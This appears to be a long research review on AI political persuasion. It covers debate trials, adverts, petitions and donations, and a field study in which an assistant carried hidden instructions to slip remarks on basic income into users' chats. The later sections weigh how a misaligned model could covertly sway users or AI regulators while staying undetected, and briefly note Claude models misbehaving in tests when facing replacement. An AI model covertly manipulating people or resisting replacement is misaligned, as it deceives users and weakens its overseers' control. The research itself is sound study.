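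Some rules slowed the human persuaders. They could not paste in text or type while waiting for a reply, so they had to write every message on the spot. Campaigners with a file of prepared answers might have come closer to matching the models. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked with. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the models' lead may not extend to persuaders whom an audience already knows and trusts, which would include a columnist people have read for years.

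The people being persuaded were paid volunteers, and many took part several times. The models' lead held in the volunteers' first sessions and in 45 of 49 subgroups, but people who would never sign up for such conversations may respond differently.

Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or a model, whereas a model's column would carry its name. The label alone may not matter much, since Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) found in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* that it did not make messages less persuasive. A reputation for bias could reduce a model's influence more. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans each talked with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party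 made the correction 28% less effective.

### Slowing the models down

In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. They still trailed the models by 4.1 points. The debaters' deficit before coaching was 6.0 points when the researchers compared each group only with the models in its own experiment. Coaching may have helped by about two points, but the researchers did not randomly assign debaters to receive it.

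The same experiment included models constrained to roughly match a debater's message length and response time, with targets of 51 words per message and a delay of 92 seconds. Unconstrained models wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second.

Instructions alone could not fix the length, because some models wrote too much and others too little. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day, using this formula:

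**new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)**

*E* is the debaters' average message length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of its conversations it has completed. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first half of its conversations, its target for the second half would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5, or 42 words.

The constrained models averaged 55 words. They were 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained ones, which put them level with the coached debaters. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned were both about 11.8 points lower out of 100. Their ratings of how much they felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much.

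Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the models' lead to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Unconstrained models made about 37 claims per conversation and constrained ones about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasiveness between humans and models.

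The experiment is strong evidence that length and speed matter, because the researchers assigned the limits at random. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims matters, because a shorter message has less room for explanation as well as for facts, and the limits on length and speed were applied together. Still, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which favours the researchers' account.

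They also could not tell why more claims would help. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If an essay works by including the right argument, one written for a varied audience should cover many objections, even though most of them won't matter to any one reader. The essay only has to look well supported if the number itself impresses people.

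### Why false claims worked about as well

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75% of the variation between groups, compared with 89% for all claims. Participants seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up, and participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

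This is unsurprising if people judge a claim by whether it sounds specific and relevant. Someone who doesn't know how many people a policy affects can't spot a wrong figure, and the next message contains several more. But in the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who were confident of the right answer became less willing to follow Claude after it had argued for the wrong one. False claims may therefore make a model less persuasive mainly when the audience already knows they are false.

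### Seven models against campaign adverts

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared models with campaign adverts, which resemble a public channel more than a live debater does. In two experiments with 19,145 people, seven models argued about whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, and whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour.

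In the first experiment, conversations with the models raised the share of people who supported the lower tuition fees by 20.3 percentage points. A video advert of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 points. On the minimum wage, the models moved 13.6% of people against the increase. The advert on that issue failed to load, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points from one of their earlier studies. The unadjusted figure in that study was 9.7 points, so much of the apparent gap between the models and the advert depends on a statistical correction for differences between the two samples. The comparison on tuition fees is more reliable.

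That advert had two thirds of the conversation's effect and took a minute or less. In a typical conversation, people read 614 words from the chatbot and wrote 68 of their own, which must have taken several minutes, so the advert may well have been more persuasive per minute.

The second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models with either a basic prompt or the fact-heavy information prompt that had worked best in the 2025 trials by Hackenburg's team. The effects below are in percentage points of people who changed sides on the question, with neutral answers counted as opposition.

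| Model | Both prompts together | Basic prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

This time the information prompt gave no overall advantage, though the figures for individual prompts are imprecise, with standard errors of 2 to 5 points. In the larger first experiment, which gave clearer results, the prompt cut the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7 points and hardly changed that of Claude Sonnet 4, from 18.5 to 19.2. The evidence that the prompt makes GPT models less persuasive is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes Claude more persuasive.

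Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 rate the use of ten strategies in 4,790 conversations. Explicit sources and numbers had no significant association with changes of opinion. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest positive association, and openly rebutting the person had the strongest negative one. These associations do not establish causation, because a model may suggest calling a representative only after someone has begun to agree, and may rebut mainly those who are resisting.

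The results complicate the claim-density account but don't refute it. The raters judged how prominent the evidence was, not how many claims a conversation contained, and recent models may include plenty of facts without being told to. But a model that just fills its essays with statistics could well do worse than one that also appeals to readers' values. Every model in the expert trials on policy, including GPT-5.4, received the information prompt, so some of them may have performed below their best.

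### Short posts and long essays

The unconstrained models in the expert trials wrote 294 words per message, and conversations had a median of six turns. A typical participant therefore read around 1,800 words, about the length of a long newsletter essay, which could hold just as many claims.

As in the quiz experiment, the human persuaders' disadvantage seems to have come largely from having to write quickly. A human columnist has more time and could fit in as many claims as a model, so the expert trials are weak evidence that a model's newsletter would be more persuasive than a good human one.

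A short post is more like a single message of around 50 words and two claims from a constrained model. The trials allow a rough estimate of how much less persuasive it would be. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or 0.17 per claim. The 2025 trials had suggested 0.3 per claim, so extra claims probably bring diminishing returns. If every doubling of the number of claims has the same effect, each doubling adds about 2.6 points.

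The constrained models, with 12 claims, had an effect of about 9.7 points. On this trend, a conversation with 20 claims would have an effect of about 11.6 points, and one with two claims about 3.0. If a static text keeps two thirds of the effect, a 1,000-word essay with 20 claims would move an attentive reader by 7.7 points and a post with two claims by 2.0. The post would need nearly four times as many attentive readers as the essay to have the same total effect. The figure for posts is less reliable because it treats a single message as a conversation with very few claims.

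Even with messages of about 55 words, the constrained models matched championship debaters who had trained against them. An account that answers replies could make more use of a model's speed, because a model could hold thousands of such conversations at a time, while a debater can hold only one or two.

### Phone calls

The expert trials were all in text, but a public channel could also be a podcast or a video series. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment on spoken persuasion led by Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University. His team recruited about 4,300 American adults in May and June 2025. Participants first answered questions about government spending on national defence and on aid to the poor. An AI with a male or female voice then phoned them to argue about one of these topics.

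Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, describes an experiment in which 14 synthetic voices delivered GPT-4o's arguments in calls lasting two to three minutes. Participants knew beforehand that they would be talking with an AI, but on average their views moved towards the side it argued for.

Male and female voices were about equally persuasive overall. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the research team's own summary, reports that female voices did worse when they argued for positions that clash with gender stereotypes. Век describes this difference as small and says it came from an exploratory analysis. Dolan reports that opinions on defence moved further than opinions on aid to the poor, and that women tended to be more open to changing their minds than men.

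The experiment varied the voice and the topic but did not compare speech with text. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. A podcast might reach people who do not read newsletters, but there is little reason to expect it to persuade each listener much more than text would.

### Petitions and donations

A misaligned model might try to get people to act as well as agree. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which models urged people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and pig farming. To sign, participants had to open a separate page and enter their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points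 in September 2025 and by 19.7 in March 2026.

The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

Across the eight strategies, effects on opinion and effects on signing had a correlation of only 0.18. This is weak evidence that the two outcomes are separate, because with eight data points the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. It also compares strategies rather than individuals, so it does not show whether people who changed their minds were more likely to sign. A better reason to separate the outcomes is that opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition,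 while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

This could give a model's newsletter more influence than its effect on opinion suggests. Subscribers are likely to be sympathetic already, and an essay can end with a link to a petition or a public consultation on AI rules. However, neither experiment tested a written appeal. Some of the extra signatures may have come simply from asking supporters to sign, which an essay can also do, but others may have depended on a back-and-forth that an essay can't provide. Signing a petition also takes little effort, so the results may not extend to more demanding actions.

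In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve.

Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is fairly precise, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. The ratio of more than three to one is much less certain, because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Claude persuaded somewhat more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

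Participants rated Claude above the canvassers, even on empathy. But giving away some of an unexpected £1 is much easier than agreeing to a monthly payment. The canvassers may also do better in person, where they can see how people react.

### What remained months later

In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments returned. After 5 to 10 months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero, and the models' lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up.

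About 14% of the models' effect remained after ten months, compared with 36% to 42% after one month in the 2025 trials. The two sets of trials used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of the effect fades in the first few weeks and a small remainder lasts much longer. If written messages fade in the same way, an essay that moved readers by 6.5 points would have an effect of about 0.9 points ten months later.

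Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later. Neither Claude's nor the canvassers' earlier appeal had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. Fading matters less when the goal is an action, because the charity keeps the first donation and a signature stays on a petition after the signer has lost interest. To influence a particular decision, a model could make its appeal in the week the decision was due.

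A model would have to return to a subject to keep opinions changed. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate, and people rarely spend 14 minutes on a chatbot's political arguments unless someone pays them. A newsletter can regularly repeat its arguments, and its subscribers have asked to receive it.

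## Persuasion in ordinary use, 2025 to 2026

Hackenburg and colleagues report that models moved opinion by 13.9 points among people who had already agreed to discuss a policy that the researchers chose. Outside a trial, someone first has to get people to start such a conversation, or the subject has to come up while they are using a chatbot for something else.

### What a conversation costs

Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of getting people to talk to a chatbot. They first ran two survey experiments with about 10,400 Americans, comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with persuasive videos, some of them real campaign adverts. The chatbots and the videos were about equally persuasive. In the first experiment, both raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition fees by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained five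 weeks later.

The researchers then tried three ways of finding people to talk with a political chatbot, and compared the cost with that of an unskippable YouTube advert.

| Method | Cost per conversation or viewing | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advert, no payment offered | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advert offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid participants from Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
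| YouTube advert | $0.05 | $100 |

If a conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, it takes 20 conversations to gain one supporter, which comes to about $74 at $3.68 per conversation. Running the model cost only about five cents per conversation. Almost all the rest was spent on finding people and paying them.

The chatbot looks cheaper than the advert because Chen and colleagues assumed that the advert would keep only 1% of its survey effect on YouTube, while the chatbot would keep all of its effect. The 1% figure was the lowest of their twelve experts' guesses. At the median guess of 14%, the advert would cost about $7 per person persuaded, far less than any of the chatbot methods. Someone who types replies is presumably paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to start, so the chatbot should lose less of its effect than the advert, but it would probably lose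 some. The researchers acknowledge that people from Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than people from Meta did.

The $53 figure also counts everyone who wrote even one statement to the chatbot. Counting only those who wrote at least two raises it to about $73, and the typical survey participant wrote four.

The limits on scale are better established. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, so conversations with all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. If people kept responding at the same rate, showing the paid Meta advert to 130 million adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and gain about 57,000 votes.

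A deployed assistant has none of these recruitment costs, because its users come to it. But they also choose what to talk about.

### What people ask chatbots about

Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbot services had 121 million daily users in March 2025. About half of American adults now use chatbots, according to *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, a 2026 analysis from the newsletter Free Systems.

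The most detailed figures on what people discuss with language models are for Claude, whose users may not be typical. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week in September. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. In about 0.01%, the user asked whom or what to vote for.

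The Free Systems analysis used a narrower measure, the share of conversations that were mainly about politics. In April and May this was about half a percent, the same as for home furnishing. It rose by about 20% in states that held primary elections in May. Nearly half of the political conversations produced an explanation, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation.

Political use rose much further in November. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. The share about elections or voting was about ten times the September figure. A change of opinion on Election Day has little time to fade before the person votes.

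Even a small share of conversations can amount to many about politics. If everyone raised politics equally often, someone who has ten conversations a week would have about 30 a year that touch on it. According to the Free Systems analysis, Facebook executives used to defend their platform by pointing out that politics made up only about 6% of what users saw, but this did little to calm people's worries.

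It is unclear whether people who ask language models about politics are easy to persuade. Velez and colleagues expect them to be unusually engaged, with opinions that are hard to change. A reader who commented on the Free Systems analysis argues instead that people ask about things they are unsure of, so the answer may influence them more.

Both could be right about different subjects. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Few voters have firm views on these contests or hear much about them elsewhere, so they would have little other information to weigh against a slanted answer. The same is probably true of the details of AI regulation.

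### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant

For their field experiment on basic income, Velez and colleagues built a chatbot platform with web search, file uploads and voice conversations, so that people could use it in place of ChatGPT or Claude. It ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 by default, and users could switch to Claude Sonnet 5 for harder tasks. People who already used another chatbot could transfer their preferences to it.

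The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. For four weeks they paid participants to use the assistant for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. In August 2026 they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

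- **Covert persuasion:** for 1,422 people, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against their existing view on universal basic income.
- **Control:** 1,106 people used the ordinary assistant.
- **Open persuasion:** 632 people used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, and then had one conversation in the final survey with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The covert instructions told the model to look for conversations that already touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes, automation or poverty, and to add one or two sentences for or against basic income "as a natural continuation, not a lecture", at most once per conversation. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked whether each remark sounded natural. If it classified a remark in a closing paragraph as forced, the platform deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

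The researchers chose basic income, a subject on which persuasion should have been easy. Few Americans have firm opinions on it, politicians from both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and it is relevant to many everyday questions about money. AI companies have also shown an interest in the policy, so a company's chatbot would more plausibly try to sway opinion on it than on abortion, for example.

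The table compares the two kinds of persuasion, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where available.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion on three questions, in SDs | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same, in steps on a five-step scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month as a yes-or-no vote, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

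The covert effect on the three questions is statistically significant on the researchers' preregistered one-sided test. The 1-point change in the vote cannot be distinguished from no change. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks, which included only one of the three questions, showed no detectable effect and no clear sign that one was building up.

### Why the effect was so small

The model rarely had a chance to argue, because basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the model mention it. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic questions as conversation starters. By the end, 60% had seen a mention, which would have taken 11 more weeks at the earlier pace. A misaligned model that can only write replies could not add such features, though a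 company could add them to its own product.

Most other political subjects would have given the model even fewer chances to persuade users. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform and everyday money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. If people discuss the supervision of AI as often as they discuss immigration, someone who has ten conversations a week would raise it once or twice a year.

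Missed exposure explains only part of the covert instructions' weaker effect. Among people who heard the assigned argument because of those instructions, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 SD, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's.

The remarks were also short: sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. But people in the covert group who saw any mention of it did so in nearly four conversations on average, so they read very roughly 200 words in such sentences over the eight weeks. Total length therefore does not seem to explain the gap. In the open conversation, the model could stay on the subject, answer objections and develop its case in sentences that did not name the policy.

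Timing may explain some of the rest. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the covert remarks were days or weeks old by the final survey. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation suited to a covert remark within 24 hours of that survey. Among them, the covert effect was 0.099 SD, nearly three times the overall figure. Among those who had one within a week of the survey, it was 0.059 SD. These groups depend on what people chose to talk about, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits Zaller's account that people give more weight to what they have heard recently.

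The tenfold gap may therefore overstate the difference in lasting influence. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as effects did in the 2025 trials by Hackenburg's team, about 0.14 SD would remain after a month, four times the covert effect. Velez and colleagues had planned to measure both effects again four weeks later, but cancelled the follow-up survey because the covert effect was so small.

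They also found that more remarks did not persuade people more. They used conversations from before the experiment to predict how many openings for such remarks each person would give the model. The third of people with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, but the covert effect was no larger among those with the most.

This is weak evidence that repetition doesn't help. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of conversations, it would be about 0.05 SD in the top third and 0.02 SD in the bottom third. Each third has so few people that both estimates would have a margin of error of about 0.06 SD, so the experiment could easily have missed the difference.

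An earlier test on the same platform suggests that covert persuasion works better when the user is already discussing the subject. During the four weeks of preparation, the researchers paid participants to talk with the assistant about social media. The assistant had hidden instructions to present social media favourably to some participants, and it gave the others a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 SD more than the balanced one, and the difference was still 0.101 SD three weeks later.

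That is five times the covert effect on basic income and nearly half the effect of the open conversation, although the subjects differ. A misaligned model would therefore influence people who ask it about a policy much more than people it has to steer towards one.

### What users noticed

People in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD each). These changes are more than three times as large as the change in their views on basic income.

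The results were only just statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the researchers treated them as exploratory. The covert group's trust in the platform did not fall, and these users sent about as many messages as the control group. But the researchers paid all participants to use the assistant, so people who disliked it had a reason to stay.

A more forceful argument would have been easier to notice. People who had the open conversation rated the chatbot 1.55 SD higher on trying to persuade them and 1.28 SD higher on bias than people who had chatted about autumn. Velez and colleagues also took 437 messages to which the covert assistant had replied by bringing up basic income, and generated new replies using the open instructions. A separate model trained to predict which answers users prefer scored the covert reply higher in 67% of all cases, and in 80% of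 those where the new reply also brought up basic income.

Companies therefore have a reason to avoid heavy persuasion, which could drive away customers. A misaligned model has a similar reason, because heavy persuasion could lead to its detection. Persuasion is especially easy to spot when a model pushes a subject into unrelated conversations, as xAI's chatbot Grok did with South African politics in May 2025.

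Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could regularly send chatbots the same questions and check whether the answers become more political. This should work well if a company changes its chatbot's instructions, because auditors can compare the answers from before and after. It would work less well against a slant present at the model's release, since there would be no earlier version for comparison. Auditors would then have to decide what a balanced answer looks like.

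### Persuasive techniques in everyday answers

Ordinary answers can contain persuasion even without hidden instructions. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They took the opening questions from popular Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general explanations, and prompted a model to play the user in one of 15 styles, such as argumentative or emotional. They told the assistant to be persuasive in some conversations and gave it only minimal instructions in others.

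Without being instructed to persuade, the models used at least one of 40 recognised persuasive techniques in 7,654 of 7,657 replies (99.96%). Of 372 highly rated human replies to the same Reddit posts, 63.4% used at least one. Models appealed to logic in 68.9% of replies, compared with 22.6% for people. People relied more on negative emotions and personal testimony than models did.

The 99.96% figure is less alarming than it sounds. If appealing to logic counts as persuasion, almost any answer that gives a reason will qualify, including a good explanation of why the sky is blue. Model replies also tend to be long, which gives them more chances to include a technique. A model labelled the techniques, and the researchers checked its labels against those of two human experts, who agreed only moderately with each other on the techniques the models used less often. The audit also didn't measure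 whether anyone changed their mind, or whether the models favoured one side of an issue.

A slant in ordinary answers could be hard to notice, partly because users already expect a chatbot to give reasons and evidence, the approach that worked best in many of the persuasion trials. A misaligned model could influence users by choosing different facts, without changing its usual style.

### Little sign of influence in elections

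Language models that are persuasive in trials may not yet have had a visible influence on politics. One possible reason is that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, as Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). He expects such bottlenecks to limit the power of these systems for the foreseeable future.

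*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looks for evidence that AI persuaded voters in the 2026 midterms and finds almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost heavily, and the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that if the adverts had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls.

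This argument is fairly weak evidence about how well models persuade. An AI-generated advert may just be an ordinary advert that was cheaper to make, and it cannot answer a viewer's objections. Many other things influence an election. If AI adverts had won Republicans one point, a four-point polling error in the other direction would have hidden the gain.

Text messages provide more direct evidence. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every million voters targeted, that is 17,000 replies and 1,700 to 3,400 long exchanges. If each long exchange had the lasting 5-point effect that Chen and colleagues assumed, the campaign would gain 85 to 170 votes. But CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns as using AI texting to hear from more voters, and only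 sometimes to persuade them.

Tadepalli's other main example is foreign propaganda. OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models, published in 2024, described five operations, none of which scored above 2 on a six-level scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Given its date, the report provides little evidence about current models. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, writes that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether the campaigns affect public opinion.

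Tadepalli concludes that trials test persuasion in unusually easy conditions, because participants have volunteered their attention and usually treat the AI as a trustworthy source. The results of Velez and colleagues fit this conclusion. But the campaigns and fake accounts in these examples were mostly unknown to their audiences and had to get noticed, while an assistant that people use every day already has their attention and some of their trust. The examples are therefore a better guide to how a new public account would fare than to how much influence existing assistants have.

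They are also a poor guide to small effects. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) likewise judges that AI is probably not yet better than professionals at persuasion in the real world, but stresses that researchers understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. Persuasion, broadly defined, also includes building relationships and capturing attention, which a 15-minute trial hardly tests.

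### How much more a determined model could do

The field experiment tested one topic and one deliberately restrained set of instructions. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election, where people have firmer views and hear many other arguments. Payments and conversation starters probably also gave their model more opportunities to persuade people than it would have had in ordinary use.

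Other features of the experiment may have reduced the effect. The researchers gave the model instructions but did not train it to persuade, and in the 2025 trials by Hackenburg's team such training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Velez and colleagues also suggest that an assistant could influence people more by drawing on biased sources when it searches the web. Their participants had used the assistant for only about four weeks beforehand and knew the study might expose them to persuasive information.

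Raising the covert effect by half would bring it to only about 0.05 SD. A larger effect would require longer arguments or more opportunities to persuade, both of which are easier to notice. A model could instead push many subjects in the same political direction, which would let it persuade in more conversations but also give auditors more places to find the slant.

Even a tiny effect could matter if enough people use the same model. Suppose ten million voters use an assistant that covertly supports a ballot proposal, and four million of them don't already favour it. If the assistant persuades 1% of those four million, the proposal gains 40,000 votes, enough to decide a close contest. But the experiment's interval for that 1% corresponds to anything from a loss of 64,000 votes to a gain of 148,000, so it is uncertain whether the assistant would help the proposal at all.

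A misaligned model would also have much better opportunities to persuade some users than others. Most people will rarely ask it about AI regulation, but an official who uses it to draft a rule on AI may discuss the subject with it for weeks. This is closer to the social media test than to the passing remarks on basic income, because the model would not need to change the subject. Those conversations would let it reach the people who supervise AI, even without a public channel.

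## Models that speak in public, 2025 to 2026

A few models already address the public under their own names, so there is some direct evidence of how many people they reach. Researchers have also tested whether an argument is less persuasive when readers know that an AI wrote it or suspect the AI of bias.

### Claude's Corner

The closest real example of a model with a newsletter is Claude's Corner. Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it on 5 January 2026. In "retirement interviews" about the model's preferences, Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its thoughts outside its replies to users. Anthropic suggested a blog, the model agreed, and the newsletter launched on the publishing platform Substack in February.

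Anthropic promised weekly essays from Opus 3 for at least three months. Its staff read each essay and post it by hand, but they don't edit it and have set a high bar for vetoing it. They planned to vary the prompts, from very minimal ones to ones that include earlier essays, news or updates about Anthropic. Because the staff choose what goes into each prompt, Opus 3 has less control over its subjects than a human columnist does.

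The review would presumably stop an openly dangerous essay, but probably not a calm, accurate one in favour of supervising AI less strictly. Anthropic expected the newsletter to discuss AI safety and said it does not necessarily endorse what Opus 3 writes.

Anthropic does not appear to have published any readership figures. Particle.news' *Anthropic Launches 'Claude’s Corner' Substack for Retired Opus 3* mentions more than 2,000 subscribers soon after the launch but gives no source. Reletter's *Claude Opus 3*, a spring 2026 entry in a newsletter directory, shows two unlabelled counts for each post, probably likes and comments. The first essay had 1,099 and 388. The latest, then two weeks old, had 383 and 137, about 35% of the first essay's counts. The first essay had been online longer, but fading curiosity probably explains some of the difference.

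About two months after the launch, the directory listed only three posts, one of them an announcement. Either the list was incomplete or the newsletter fell well short of its weekly schedule. It is unclear whether the essays continued after the promised three months.

Much of the early audience probably came from publicity. Anthropic itself announced the newsletter, and news sites covered it. Another newsletter, by Claude Opus 4.5, comes from the AI Village, a project in which several models work together. It had no comparable launch, and Reletter shows counts of 4 to 21 for its recent posts.

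The press reaction had little to do with persuasion. Engadget's *Like so many other retirees, Claude Opus 3 now has a Substack* (2026) joked that Opus 3 was clearly new to blogging because it had forgotten to ask readers to subscribe. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* argued that when a company talks about a model's preferences and gives it a newsletter, vulnerable people are more likely to believe that chatbots are conscious, and that Anthropic was risking their mental health for publicity.

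Anthropic's defence is that it doesn't know whether its models have moral status, so it makes sense to act on their preferences when doing so requires few resources. The Decoder also mentions a safety motive. Some Claude models behaved badly in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement, and making retirement less threatening might reduce this behaviour.

The Decoder's complaint is somewhat relevant to influence. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against OpenAI's decision to shut down GPT-4o, which some users described as a friend. People this attached to a model seem especially likely to subscribe to its newsletter and may also be more inclined to trust its arguments.

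### Grok in public threads

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a much larger audience. Since March 2025, people on X have been able to tag Grok's account in a thread and get a public reply. Grok is only partly like a columnist, because users still decide when it posts and on what topic.

In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) analysed 169,137 of these requests, made from March to May 2025. About 80% were replies to an existing post. People most often wanted information (37%) or asked whether something was true (18%), and 38% of the exchanges touched on politics. More than three quarters of the users asked only once.

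The median answer from Grok got 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. Grok usually answered within three minutes, but people typically tagged it about five hours after the thread began, when many readers had presumably moved on.

Together, the answers still get many views. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and a similar bot from Perplexity between February and September 2025. These were 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, which implies a total of about 22 million. If each interaction produced one answer and the median of 44 views applied to all the answers, half of them, or 11 million, would have had at least 44 views each, for a total of at least 480 million. A view only means that the answer appeared on someone's screen, and one person can account for many views.

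*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) compared Grok's posts with people's posts in 182,707 threads from March to October 2025. It left out each thread's opening post, since opening posts usually get far more attention than replies.

| Average per post | People | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 54.5 | 38.8 |
| Replies | 4.48 | 2.55 |
| Reposts | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| Quotes | 0.55 | 0.68 |

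These averages are far above the zero likes that a typical answer gets, probably because a few very popular posts raise them. The two teams also sampled threads differently. Some of the gap between Grok and people arises because they post in different threads. Within the same thread, Grok got 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people did.

Migliarini and colleagues suggest that people are willing to question Grok but not to reward it socially, because it has a neutral tone and no identity that they share. A simpler possible explanation for the missing replies is that a clear answer leaves less to argue about. If so, the gap in replies is weak evidence of how much Grok influences readers.

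People often asked Grok to settle political arguments. One user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates it would choose on competence and credibility, and Grok gave Peter Obi "a narrow edge". An answer like that can reach more voters in a public thread than in a private chat, where only the person who asked sees it.

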